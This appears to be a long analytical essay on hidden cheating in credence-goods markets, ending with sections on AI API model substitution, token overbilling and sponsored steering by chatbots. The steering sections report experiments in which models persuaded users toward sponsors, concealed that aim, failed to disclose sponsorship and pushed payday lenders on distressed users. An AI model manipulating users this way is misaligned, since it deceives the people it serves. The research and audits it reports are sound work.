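The extra €59 for the computer is a diffuse harm. The insurer pays it instead of the customer, then passes it on to all its policyholders, each of whom pays far less than a cent. Nobody has much reason to complain about a single repair, and the insurer, which has the most reason, wasn't there to see it.

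In other markets, the customer gains from the misconduct and outsiders are harmed. Many American states require owners to have their cars' exhaust tested, often by a private garage. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, studied this market in California and found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. They also favoured garages that failed fewer cars in general. Reputation works here as Hanson would hope, in that it gives garages a good reason not to invent faults, but it also gives them an equally good reason to overlook real ones.

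*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examines how competition affects vehicle emissions tests, using records of 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The data are observational, so places with many garages may differ in other ways. Regulation also limits the price of a test, which leaves garages with fewer legitimate ways to compete, so the effect may be weaker where firms can cut prices. Drivers notice leniency, know which garage provided it and can easily go back. These conditions normally allow competition to remove a harm, but here they make it worse, because the people who breathe the exhaust don't choose the garage.

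Credit ratings may be another case. A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency to rate them, and investors rely on the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared industries and years in which Fitch's market share differed. Where Fitch had grown, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

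This evidence is weaker than the evidence on exhaust tests. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined it in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and attributed the pattern to differences between industries that had nothing to do with Fitch. When they allowed for these, they found no inflation of ratings. So the credit-rating result is at best disputed, although the incentive it describes is real enough. (Researchers have tested a remedy for the same incentive among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they changed who chose and paid the auditor.)

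### Two cases of concealed pollution

Hanson's example of a diffuse harm was pollution. For decades, DuPont used the chemical C8 to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, and released some of it into the air and the Ohio River. By 1984, the company's own tests had found C8 in local drinking water. The public learned about it only after a farmer whose cattle were dying sued in 1999 and his lawyer obtained internal documents. A panel of scientists later found probable links between C8 and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017, DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, settled about 3,550 injury claims for $671 million.

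In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2017) asked whether polluting was a mistake from DuPont's point of view, given that the affair cost the company about a billion dollars. They concluded from internal documents that the managers understood the risk and were adequately supervised. Shapira and Zingales also concluded that, given a reasonable estimate of the odds of being caught, polluting was the profitable choice when the company made it, even though preventing the pollution would have cost less than the damage it did to people's health.

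A very large penalty can fail to deter if it arrives decades later. Suppose that in 1984 the managers had known that the whole billion would fall due in 2017. At a discount rate of 8% a year, it would have been worth about $79 million in 1984. If they also thought there was only a one-in-four chance of ever having to pay, the expected cost was about $20 million, and any cleanup that cost more than that would have lowered expected profits. These inputs are illustrative and not taken from Shapira and Zingales. Teflon's customers had little influence on the outcome, because they were mostly not the people drinking the water.

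Volkswagen's customers had even less reason to complain. The company sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, the cars performed well but emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

A non-profit research group and regulators exposed Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions, rather than customers or competitors. The International Council on Clean Transportation paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on the road, expecting to show that American diesels were clean. In 2014, the engineers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit. Californian and federal regulators investigated, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. Rival carmakers had the equipment and expertise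 to find it earlier, and an obvious commercial motive to do so. Some may have preferred not to draw attention to diesel emissions, since Daimler and Fiat Chrysler later settled American claims over their own diesel cars.

### How much does nobody find?

Both scandals came to light partly by luck, so similar cases may have gone undiscovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates how much corporate fraud goes undetected. It uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after the Enron scandal. All of the firm's clients had to find new auditors, who, along with investors and journalists, examined these companies unusually closely.

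Suppose fraud is exposed at 10 in every 1,000 ordinary companies over some period, and at 30 in every 1,000 former Andersen clients. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, ordinary companies must have at least 20 more frauds per 1,000 that nobody has found, so normal scrutiny catches at most a third. It would catch a smaller share if some of the Andersen clients' frauds also stayed hidden, so the method gives a lower bound on undetected fraud.

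The invented numbers match the paper's main result that about one in three corporate frauds is detected in normal times. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. They put the cost at 1.6% of the companies' stock-market value each year, or $830 billion in 2021.

The estimate's main weakness is that it assumes Andersen's clients were typical. The paper argues that they were, but if an auditor as troubled as Andersen attracted worse companies, the estimate is too high. The cost figure is even less certain, because it includes losses from frauds that nobody has detected. The victims are also investors, and customers might be better or worse at noticing fraud. Even so, this is some of the best evidence against using the number of known scandals to conclude that hidden harms are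 rare. If two thirds of frauds stay hidden in companies that publish accounts and pay auditors to check them, it would be surprising if cheating that nobody audits were discovered more often.

### The case for "rare"

Most of these studies are obviously biased against Hanson's position, because researchers look for fraud where they expect to find it, not in ordinary purchases such as bread. The taxi passengers who fared worst had also told their drivers that they were uninformed. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) stresses that most drivers were honest.

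The figures are lower in less suspicious markets or where customers are less helpless. Rasch and Waibel used data from an automobile club's undercover tests of 134 German garages, and only 4.5% of the garages billed for a repair they hadn't done. That figure is low, though it is a minimum because it leaves out unneeded work. Garages with more competitors within ten kilometres also overcharged less often, as Hanson would predict. Garages in financial trouble overcharged more often, and strong competition can cause financial trouble, so the overall effect of competition is unclear.

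Customers can also learn from each other. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, took laptops with a loose memory module to 58 repair shops in Berlin. The repair requires pushing the module back into its slot, and every shop fixed the laptop. Shops with above-median online ratings charged €43.48 on average, and the others charged €59.52. The difference was barely statistically significant, but an earlier round in other cities had found the same pattern.

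This result is more encouraging than it first looks, because reviewers can't tell whether a repair was necessary. They mostly judged whether the shop was friendly and the computer worked, and friendly shops apparently tended to be honest. But the ratings helped only after filtering. Yelp recommends some reviews as reliable and sets the rest aside. Good reviews that Yelp recommended were associated with lower prices, and good reviews that it had set aside with higher prices, as one would expect if some shops were writing their own reviews.

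The earlier round also shows how much a fraud rate depends on the definition. Kerschbamer and colleagues say that about 40% of shops charged prices indicative of mistreatment, because 42% charged more than the average diagnosis fee of €36.47. That seems too harsh, since many honest shops will charge more than the average. A stricter measure is whether a shop claimed to have done other work that the laptop didn't need. When the customer said nothing misleading, 5 of 71 shops (7%) did so, compared with 10 of 46 (22%) when the customer suggested a more serious fault or named a high price limit.

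Official grades are another possible remedy. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene inspection grades in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers paid attention to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. This became a standard example of market discipline through disclosure.

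The health result looks weaker since Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined it with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They point out that a record salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. Nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same improvement. Kitchens may still have become cleaner, but the rise in scores is weak evidence of that, because inspectors who know that a B will hurt a restaurant may give As more freely.

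### Frequency and size

The harm from cheating depends on how much customers lose as well as how often they are cheated. Drivers overcharged foreigners on 23% of rides, and dentists recommended unneeded fillings on 28% of visits. These rates are similar, but the expected loss was about €0.70 per ride for the foreign passenger and would be about 149 francs per visit for a patient like the one in the Swiss study who accepted the advice. The patient might also lose some healthy tooth.

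Volkswagen is the opposite case, in which a single decision affected millions of cars. *Impact of the Volkswagen Emissions Control Defeat Device on US Public Health* (Barrett et al., 2015) estimated that the extra pollution from about 482,000 of the cars in the United States would cause 59 early deaths, with a social cost of roughly $450 million. That is about $1.40 for each person in the country, too little for anyone to sue over. The harm isn't actually spread so evenly, but the families of the 59 cannot know that they are the ones affected.

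Harms like Volkswagen's may well be as rare as Hanson says if we count firms or decisions. But the share of transactions that involve hidden cheating is small in some markets and about a quarter in others. The markets where it is common make up a substantial part of the economy, since health care alone accounts for about a tenth of income in rich countries. Most sellers in most of the studies were honest, but much of that honesty probably depended on the seller's character, because customers had no way to enforce it.

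Tang (2020), in *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision*, found that some New York taxi drivers took detours almost every time, while the others almost never did. In a city with thousands of drivers, a passenger who meets a dishonest one will probably get an honest one next time. But three or four firms handle most of the business in AI models, so a hidden practice at one of them could affect a large share of customers every time they used its models.

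## Do customers get the AI model and the usage they are billed for?

Companies that build software on AI models usually reach them through an API, an interface that lets their programs send requests to a model on the provider's computers. The customer sends a prompt and gets back text and a count of the tokens it has to pay for, but it can't verify which model wrote the text or whether the count is right. A provider could therefore run a cheaper model than the one it charges for, or inflate the count, and the text might look much the same. In the terms of the four-seller market, both are overcharging, and running a cheaper model can also be undertreatment.

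### What can a provider change without telling anyone?

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the first problem, called model substitution, in which a provider advertises and bills for one model but runs another. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, a model from a different company, or the advertised model at lower numerical precision. Lowering the precision, known as quantization, means rounding each of the billions of numbers that make up most of a language model to 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. This saves memory and computing time but makes the model somewhat less accurate. A provider might also redirect requests to a less busy model when demand is high, without meaning to cheat anyone, but its customers still don't get the model they ordered.

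Some of these substitutions harm customers much more than others. Cai and colleagues gave several open models a standard test of general knowledge. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2%, its 8-bit version 77.8%, and the much smaller Llama-3-8B 62.8%. On questions like these, a customer who paid for Llama-3-70B would lose very little by getting the 8-bit version but a great deal by getting Llama-3-8B. Rounding sometimes does more damage. It lowered Llama-3-8B's score on a mathematics test from 20.4% to 15.2%.

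### How do outsiders test for substitution?

Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models could name their family and maker but gave the correct size or precision less than 5% of the time. Comparing a service's answers word for word with those of a trusted copy doesn't work either, because a model's wording is partly random. Even with the randomness turned off, the services that Cai and colleagues tested never gave exactly the same answers as a local copy, probably because of different hardware and software.

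Auditors therefore look for patterns across many answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step way to do this.

1. Send 100 ordinary prompts to the service and collect one answer to each.
2. Give the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and collect 100 answers to each.
3. Score every answer by how far down the trusted copy's list of likely next words its words come, on average.
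4. For each prompt, find where the service's answer ranks among the trusted copy's 100.

If the service runs the same model in the same way, every rank is equally likely, so about 10 of its 100 answers should land in each tenth of the ranking. Suppose instead that 25 of them land in the tenth with the least likely words. That would almost never happen by chance, so the service must be running a different model or running the same one differently. (The actual test measures how uneven the ranks are overall.)

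The test detects 4-bit versions reasonably well and 8-bit versions badly. For two of the three models that Zhu and colleagues rounded to 8 bits, it flagged the change about 5% of the time, which is roughly how often it would flag an honest service. This weakness matters less because the rounding that is hardest to detect usually does the least damage. A provider that expects audits can also try to defeat them, and Zhu and colleagues haven't tried their test on a provider that knows exactly how it works.

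A failed test doesn't prove that anyone cheated. When Zhu and colleagues checked live services, an older test flagged one model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, in every trial. The service had left out the space at the start of each answer. Once the researchers put it back, the test flagged the model in only 21% of trials. A small Llama model on two other commercial services failed the new test more than 96% of the time, but the test can't identify the cause.

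The larger limitation is that the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model. Anyone with the right hardware can download Llama and use their own copy to check a company that hosts it. Outsiders can't download GPT-5 or Claude, so they have nothing to compare the official service with. At best, they can check resellers against the official service.

### An audit of unofficial resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what it calls shadow APIs, services that resell access to GPT, Gemini and other models, including to customers in countries such as China where some official providers don't sell. The resellers break the official providers' terms. The paper identifies 17 of these services, 15 of them run by individuals who don't make their identity clear. Many of the customers are researchers, since the services appear in the code of 187 academic papers,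 116 of which were accepted by peer-reviewed journals or conferences.

Zhang and colleagues then tested 24 endpoints, covering eight models at each of three popular services. They used fingerprinting, which sends a set of revealing questions and matches the answers to the nearest model in a database. On trial services where the researchers knew the true model, it was right 96% of the time. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (46%) matched something other than the advertised model. Two of the services sold a model as GPT-5 that looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of them charged the full official price of GPT-5. The third service charged 9% above the official price for a GPT-4o-mini that looked like another small open model.

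Not all of the 11 look like cheap models sold as expensive ones. Four matched a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, including one that matched GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, a switch unlikely to save a reseller money. Some of the other matches may be wrong too. Two services matched GLM-4-9B instead of GPT-5, but their scores on a hard mathematics competition were only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official ones, and GLM-4-9B should have scored far lower. Fingerprinting picks the closest match among the models it has on record, so it can correctly detect a change but misidentify the model.

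Fingerprinting identified Gemini-2.5-flash as the right model at three resellers, but the model answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 83.82% on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning turned off or sharply reduced to save money. The three resellers' scores were nearly identical, which may point to a shared cause, such as common software or a common supplier, more than to three separate decisions to cheat.

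Zhang and colleagues caution that different scores or response times show that an endpoint doesn't reproduce the official one, but not why. A fingerprint that matches a specific other model supports a claim of substitution without proving it, and the reseller's intent remains unknown. They also don't extend their results to the 14 services they didn't test, so the evidence covers only part of a grey market. The study gives no reason to think that OpenAI or Google sells one model under another's name, but it couldn't have detected this because it used their official services as the standard.

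Paying more didn't seem to protect the resellers' customers. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between an endpoint's price and how far its accuracy fell. They say this refutes the idea that price signals quality, but that conclusion is too strong because they could easily have missed a modest relation with only 24 endpoints.

### Who counts the tokens?

A provider can also serve the right model but overcharge by misreporting how many tokens it generated. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. When a user asks for the oldest city in the world, a model might produce "Damascus" from two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

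Artola Velasco and colleagues argue that payment per token rewards providers for overreporting tokens, and that competition can increase the reward. They don't claim to have caught a provider doing this. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens. A rival runs the same model, advertises a price of $8, and reports 1,250 tokens for every 1,000 that the model produces. Both collect one cent for a 1,000-token answer, but the rival looks 20% cheaper and will attract customers. A customer could catch this by sending the same large batch of prompts to both and comparing the total bills. That works only if both offer the same model, because different models split text differently and write answers of different lengths.

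The proposed remedy is to charge by the character. A provider can gain from misreporting how it split a text into tokens unless every possible split costs the same. One possible split is into single characters, so if a bill is the sum of its token prices, the price of any text must equal the sum of the prices of its characters. If all characters have the same price, the bill is that price times the number of characters. With four characters per token on average, the honest provider above would charge $2.50 per million characters, and "Damascus" would cost 0.002 cents however the provider split it. Customers can verify the quantity by counting the characters themselves.

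This remedy has gaps. A provider could still make its model wordier. Many models also reason in hidden text before they answer, and customers who pay for that text can't count its characters. An honest provider would also lose money on some answers, especially in languages whose tokens contain few characters.

Another option is to make providers reveal how probable each token was, so that customers can dispute an unlikely split of the text into tokens. This would limit the cheating but not end it. For one small Llama model, Artola Velasco and colleagues estimated that a provider could still overbill by 0.3% to 11%, depending on the model's settings, without reporting anything implausible.

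### When quality falls by accident

A customer who suspects cheating also has to rule out software faults, which can have the same symptoms. Three such faults made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The first began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. The second began on August 25 and put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and obvious errors into some code. The third began at about the same time and sometimes made the system discard the most likely next token.

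Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their reports apart from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. On August 29, a routine change made the first fault much worse. At its peak two days later, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, while other users saw nothing wrong, so the reports contradicted each other. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, a month after the fault began, and it reached every platform by September 18. The fault with the Thai characters lasted only eight days, probably in part because anybody can notice Thai in an English answer, while a slightly worse answer looks like an ordinary bad one.

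Anthropic ran the service and still needed weeks to trace the cause. Its quality tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company states that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and the technical detail in its account makes an accident believable, but customers have far less information than Anthropic and couldn't check this themselves.

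The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that on March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding assistant from high to medium because some users faced very long waits. Internal tests had suggested that this would reduce quality only slightly. Users soon found the tool less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. By April 20 it had also fixed two other problems, which were accidental. The API and the model itself hadn't changed, but users of the coding assistant were getting less reasoning from the same model.

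Competition seems to have helped here. Fortune (2026) reported that several power users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that Anthropic reset everyone's usage limits. These customers noticed the loss, blamed the right company and could switch to another provider. But the reversal took almost five weeks, and programmers are better placed than most customers to judge what they are getting.

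### Which sellers have reason to cheat?

Which of the four conditions fail depends on the harm and the customer. Customers rarely notice a padded token count or a small loss of precision. They may notice a larger loss of quality but struggle to trace it, because bad answers have many causes. Most API customers can switch, but a researcher in a country where OpenAI doesn't sell may only be able to move from one reseller to another. Anonymous sellers are also hard to sue.

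The last condition, that a provider loses more than it gains by cheating, probably holds for large providers but not for small resellers. Artola Velasco and colleagues consider the objection that no provider would risk its reputation by misreporting tokens. They reply that companies have often taken such risks when the incentives were strong, and that many smaller providers have less reputation to lose. The second reply matters more, and putting some invented numbers into the reputation condition from the credence-goods model shows why.

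Suppose a large provider earns a margin of $40 on every $100 of monthly sales, and overbilling would add $10. If it values next month's money at 95% of this month's, honesty pays as long as each customer has at least a 1.3% chance per month of noticing the overbilling and leaving. Suppose a reseller earns $10 on every $100 and could save $80 by serving a cheap open model. Four of the 17 resellers have already shut down, so assume this one values next month's money at only half of this month's. Honesty would then pay only if the monthly chance of losing each customer were at least 800%, which is impossible, so cheating pays even if every customer finds out and leaves after a month.

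A practice that customers can't detect would fall below even a 1.3% threshold. A large provider's restraint would then depend on its honesty and on the risk that an employee will reveal the practice.

### What would make cheating easier to catch?

Buying directly from the company that makes the model is the simplest protection, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it whenever possible. This removes the reseller, but the customer still has to trust that company.

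Independent testing helps most with open models, where every customer of a service can use the results of one audit. Some websites already test resellers, and some resellers now display "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages. A dishonest reseller can display the same badge, so a badge alone is no more reliable than the promises in the four-seller market.

Hardware attestation is harder to fake. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a sealed area and produce a signed record of the software and model files loaded there, which the customer can compare with a published record. For a closed model, the published record could be a checksum, which identifies a file without revealing its contents. When Cai and colleagues tested a small Llama model handling 64 requests at once, using the sealed area reduced total output by less than 3% and lengthened the wait for the first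 token by 16%. Attestation would shift some of the customer's trust from the provider to the chip maker.

An honest provider could use attestation to win customers from rivals who can't produce the same record. But it has to install the system first, and it has little commercial reason to do so unless customers ask, which they are unlikely to do if they have never noticed a substitution.

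## Can users tell when an AI assistant is steering them toward a sponsor?

*Steering* means shaping an assistant's advice to serve someone other than the user. It can happen even when customers get exactly the model they paid for. Whoever runs an assistant usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before each conversation and that the user doesn't see. They can add one sentence telling the model to favour a sponsor's products.

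Steering is a hidden harm because the user never sees the answer that an impartial assistant would have given. Someone who buys and enjoys a novel the assistant praised can't tell whether they would have enjoyed another one more. Disliking the novel is only weak evidence of steering, since honest advisers also recommend books that disappoint. On a search page, a shopper can scroll past the ads to the ordinary results, but in a conversation the same paragraph may both answer the question and promote a product.

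### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how far an assistant can shift people's choices and how many of them notice. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software treated a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average, and people who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

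Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, and participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

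| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

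Replacing the search page with a chatbot alone made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but telling the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled that share. The five models didn't differ significantly.

The chatbots seem to have succeeded mostly by making the alternatives look worse. They added caveats to unsponsored books much more often than to sponsored ones, or described the unsponsored books in a flat sentence or two. In Salvi and colleagues' analysis, these habits predicted a sponsored choice better than praise did, but this is only a correlation because the models chose their own tactics. Outright false claims were rare, so checking the chatbots' facts would have caught very little of the steering.

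Labels helped less than the researchers had predicted. The share choosing a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The study doesn't rule out an effect, because the margin of error includes a drop of about 12 points and the labelled group took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one. But even a 12-point drop would leave nearly half of the participants choosing a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people learn from a label that a book is sponsored, but not that the chatbot's arguments are part of the promotion.

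The low detection score under concealment combines how many participants noticed bias with whether they named the right books. When the chatbot hid its aim, 14.6% of participants noticed some bias, compared with 22.3% when it didn't. The scores for the search page imply that about 12% reported bias there too, so a concealed sales pitch raised hardly more suspicion than an ordinary search page. The suspicions about the chatbot were more accurate, however, since 68% of the books that people named were sponsored, compared with 24% on the search page. Someone who collected thousands of such complaints might therefore have found the pattern.

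Concealment also had a cost for the sponsor. It cut the chatbot's advantage over the search page from 38.8 points to 18.3.

The experiment shows that the chatbot changed people's choices, but it doesn't show that they lost much. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those who had faced persuasion kept it about as often as the others. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 points. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. It could also mean that one popular book is nearly as good as another, so a nudge between them does little harm. The sponsored books were a random fifth of the catalogue, but in a real market the sponsors with the highest margins can pay the most. Real shoppers can look elsewhere, which the researchers asked participants not to do.

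More people noticed the steering in an earlier experiment, but the assistant still swayed those who did. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 steer people toward one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. They estimated that 36% would have chosen the other product if the assistant had pushed that one instead. About 39% didn't notice the steering.

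Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 to spend on clothing from Amazon and let them keep the change. People who shopped with ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than those who used ordinary search, and a version of ChatGPT told to push more expensive items raised spending by more than a euro. The clothes bought with the assistants had no better customer ratings, though ratings are an imperfect measure of quality. The ordinary assistants were not told to steer anyone, but they tended to recommend established brands, so buyers can overpay even when nobody has paid for the recommendation.

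### A choice with a wrong answer

Some financial products are worse than others for everyone, whereas nobody can say which novel a reader should have bought. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two funds that followed the same imaginary index and differed only in their fees. One fund charged less for each purchase, and the other charged less for withdrawing the money.

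Suppose two funds track the same index. Fund A charges $1 per purchase and 4% of the final value, while fund B charges $2 and 2%. If the index doesn't move, a $100 purchase leaves 99 × 0.96 = $95.04 in A after fees and 98 × 0.98 = $96.04 in B. Any change in the index scales both amounts equally, so B pays more whether the market rises or falls. Someone who invests $30 at a time would do better with A, which leaves $27.84 compared with B's $27.44. In both cases one fund is strictly better, but it takes some arithmetic to see which.

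A chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, promoted either the better or the worse fund, chosen at random. Compared with no advice, the share of people who chose correctly rose by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and fell by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. By these figures, a chatbot would have to promote the better fund about 55% of the time to do more good than harm.

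People could, in principle, have worked out the answer from the fees and caught bad advice before acting on it. The chatbot was just as influential in a version where investors knew about the conflict of interest. In that version, the chatbot belonged to the investor's bank, and another participant played the bank and earned a bonus if the advice worked.

Greubel and colleagues also paid human advisers a commission to promote one fund or the other. The humans moved choices in the same directions as the chatbot, but by less. When the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of correct choices was 13.6 percentage points lower than when a human did. Most of the human advisers were amateurs, and the gap was smaller, but still present, with working financial advisers.

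### What models do with a hint

The researchers in these experiments ordered the chatbots to persuade. A company might prefer a milder instruction that would be less embarrassing if leaked, so it matters how models respond to a suggestion. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants and suggested that they prioritise certain sponsoring airlines. Each model then had to choose between a sponsored flight and a comparable one that cost about half as much.

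Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

A model that rarely favoured sponsors could still fail to disclose them. In another test, users asked to book a particular airline, and models often brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues report that Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose a recommendation's sponsorship 98% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so 89% of the time. These are 2025 models following invented instructions, so the results don't show what any company actually tells its assistant. But they suggest that a company could steer customers without specially training its model, and that some models would resist more than others.

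*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open models and two of the OpenAI models from the original study. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average (range 17% to 81%). When a user described financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, the two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials. The researchers counted promotions by searching for the lenders' names, which would also count warnings against them, but after reading 30 replies they judged such errors very rare.

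The exact rates deserve some caution because Maier and colleagues found that small choices in how they scored the answers could change the results greatly. An early version of their test put one rate at 4.7%, when the original study implied about 65%, because the model grading the answers repeatedly ran out of space before giving a verdict.

The most useful finding is a defence that any user could try, which is to ask for a neutral comparison table first. When the user's message included this request, about 30 tokens long, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53.0% to zero for the OpenAI models. Once both prices were side by side, the models almost never recommended the option that cost twice as much.

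Neither flight study measured how many users would think to ask for a neutral table. In the book experiment, fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and people who suspect nothing have little reason to ask. If 10% of users asked, the open models' average would fall only from 46.9% to about 42%. The request also works best for things like flights, where price decides the choice. In a table of novels, the assistant could easily describe one more favorably than another, and no table can include an option that the operator has withheld from the assistant.

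As with the hotel's parking fee, an honest rival has little to gain from advertising the table request, because people who learn about it can keep using the sponsored assistant.

### Ads and promises in late 2026

Advertising in assistants is now a substantial business, though the ads providers openly run are much tamer than the ones in the experiments. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which is less than a dollar a year per weekly user. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the number of countries with ads at 89 and reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

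Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users* reports that, at launch, adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan could see labeled ads below ChatGPT's answers, but not in conversations about health, mental health or politics. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said a few months earlier that letting companies pay for a higher ranking would be "catastrophic". In a later update, OpenAI (2026) promised that ChatGPT's answers "remain independent and unbiased".

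*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Microsoft puts ads below Copilot's answers, with a line that explains their connection to the conversation. Google shows ads above and below AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, and in some countries within them. According to the paper, no publicly documented system is known to auction space inside the text of an answer. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* reports that the search company Perplexity and Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, have also carried ads.

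Outsiders can check where the ads appear. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit by Emma Lurie and three colleagues, who set up 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and collected 3,602 ads. The ads were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI had promised. The audit covered the ads and who received them, so it can't show whether the answers had shifted in the advertisers' favour.

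OpenAI has arranged some outside checks for its advertisers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* reports that two verification firms, DoubleVerify and IAS, are running pilots that help brands keep their ads out of unsuitable conversations. Advertisers can insist on this because they pay for each campaign and can take their money elsewhere. Users would need someone to check whether the answers themselves favor sponsors, and they have no comparable bargaining power to demand it.

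Researchers could compare the answers that accounts with and without ads receive. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a hotel chain in 20% of answers to accounts without ads and 22% of answers to accounts with them. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 6,500 answers from each kind of account. Lurie and colleagues ran more than 127,000 conversations, so this is feasible for researchers, but no ordinary user could do it. Even a clear difference wouldn't prove steering, because OpenAI might give free and paying users different models.

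No public evidence shows that advertisers have influenced ChatGPT's answers, but Schneier on Security notes that many users already believe they have seen paid placements in them. If those users are wrong, OpenAI is losing trust because of a false belief that it can't easily disprove.

### Can competition enforce the promise?

Competition can discipline the visible part of advertising reasonably well. Anyone can see whether a screen has an ad on it, and people who dislike ads can pay to avoid them or use another assistant. OpenAI itself sells freedom from ads through its Plus and Pro plans, and at launch it let free users turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages. (The option to pay is worth less to people with little money, and in the audit, accounts that simulated lower-income users received more ads.)

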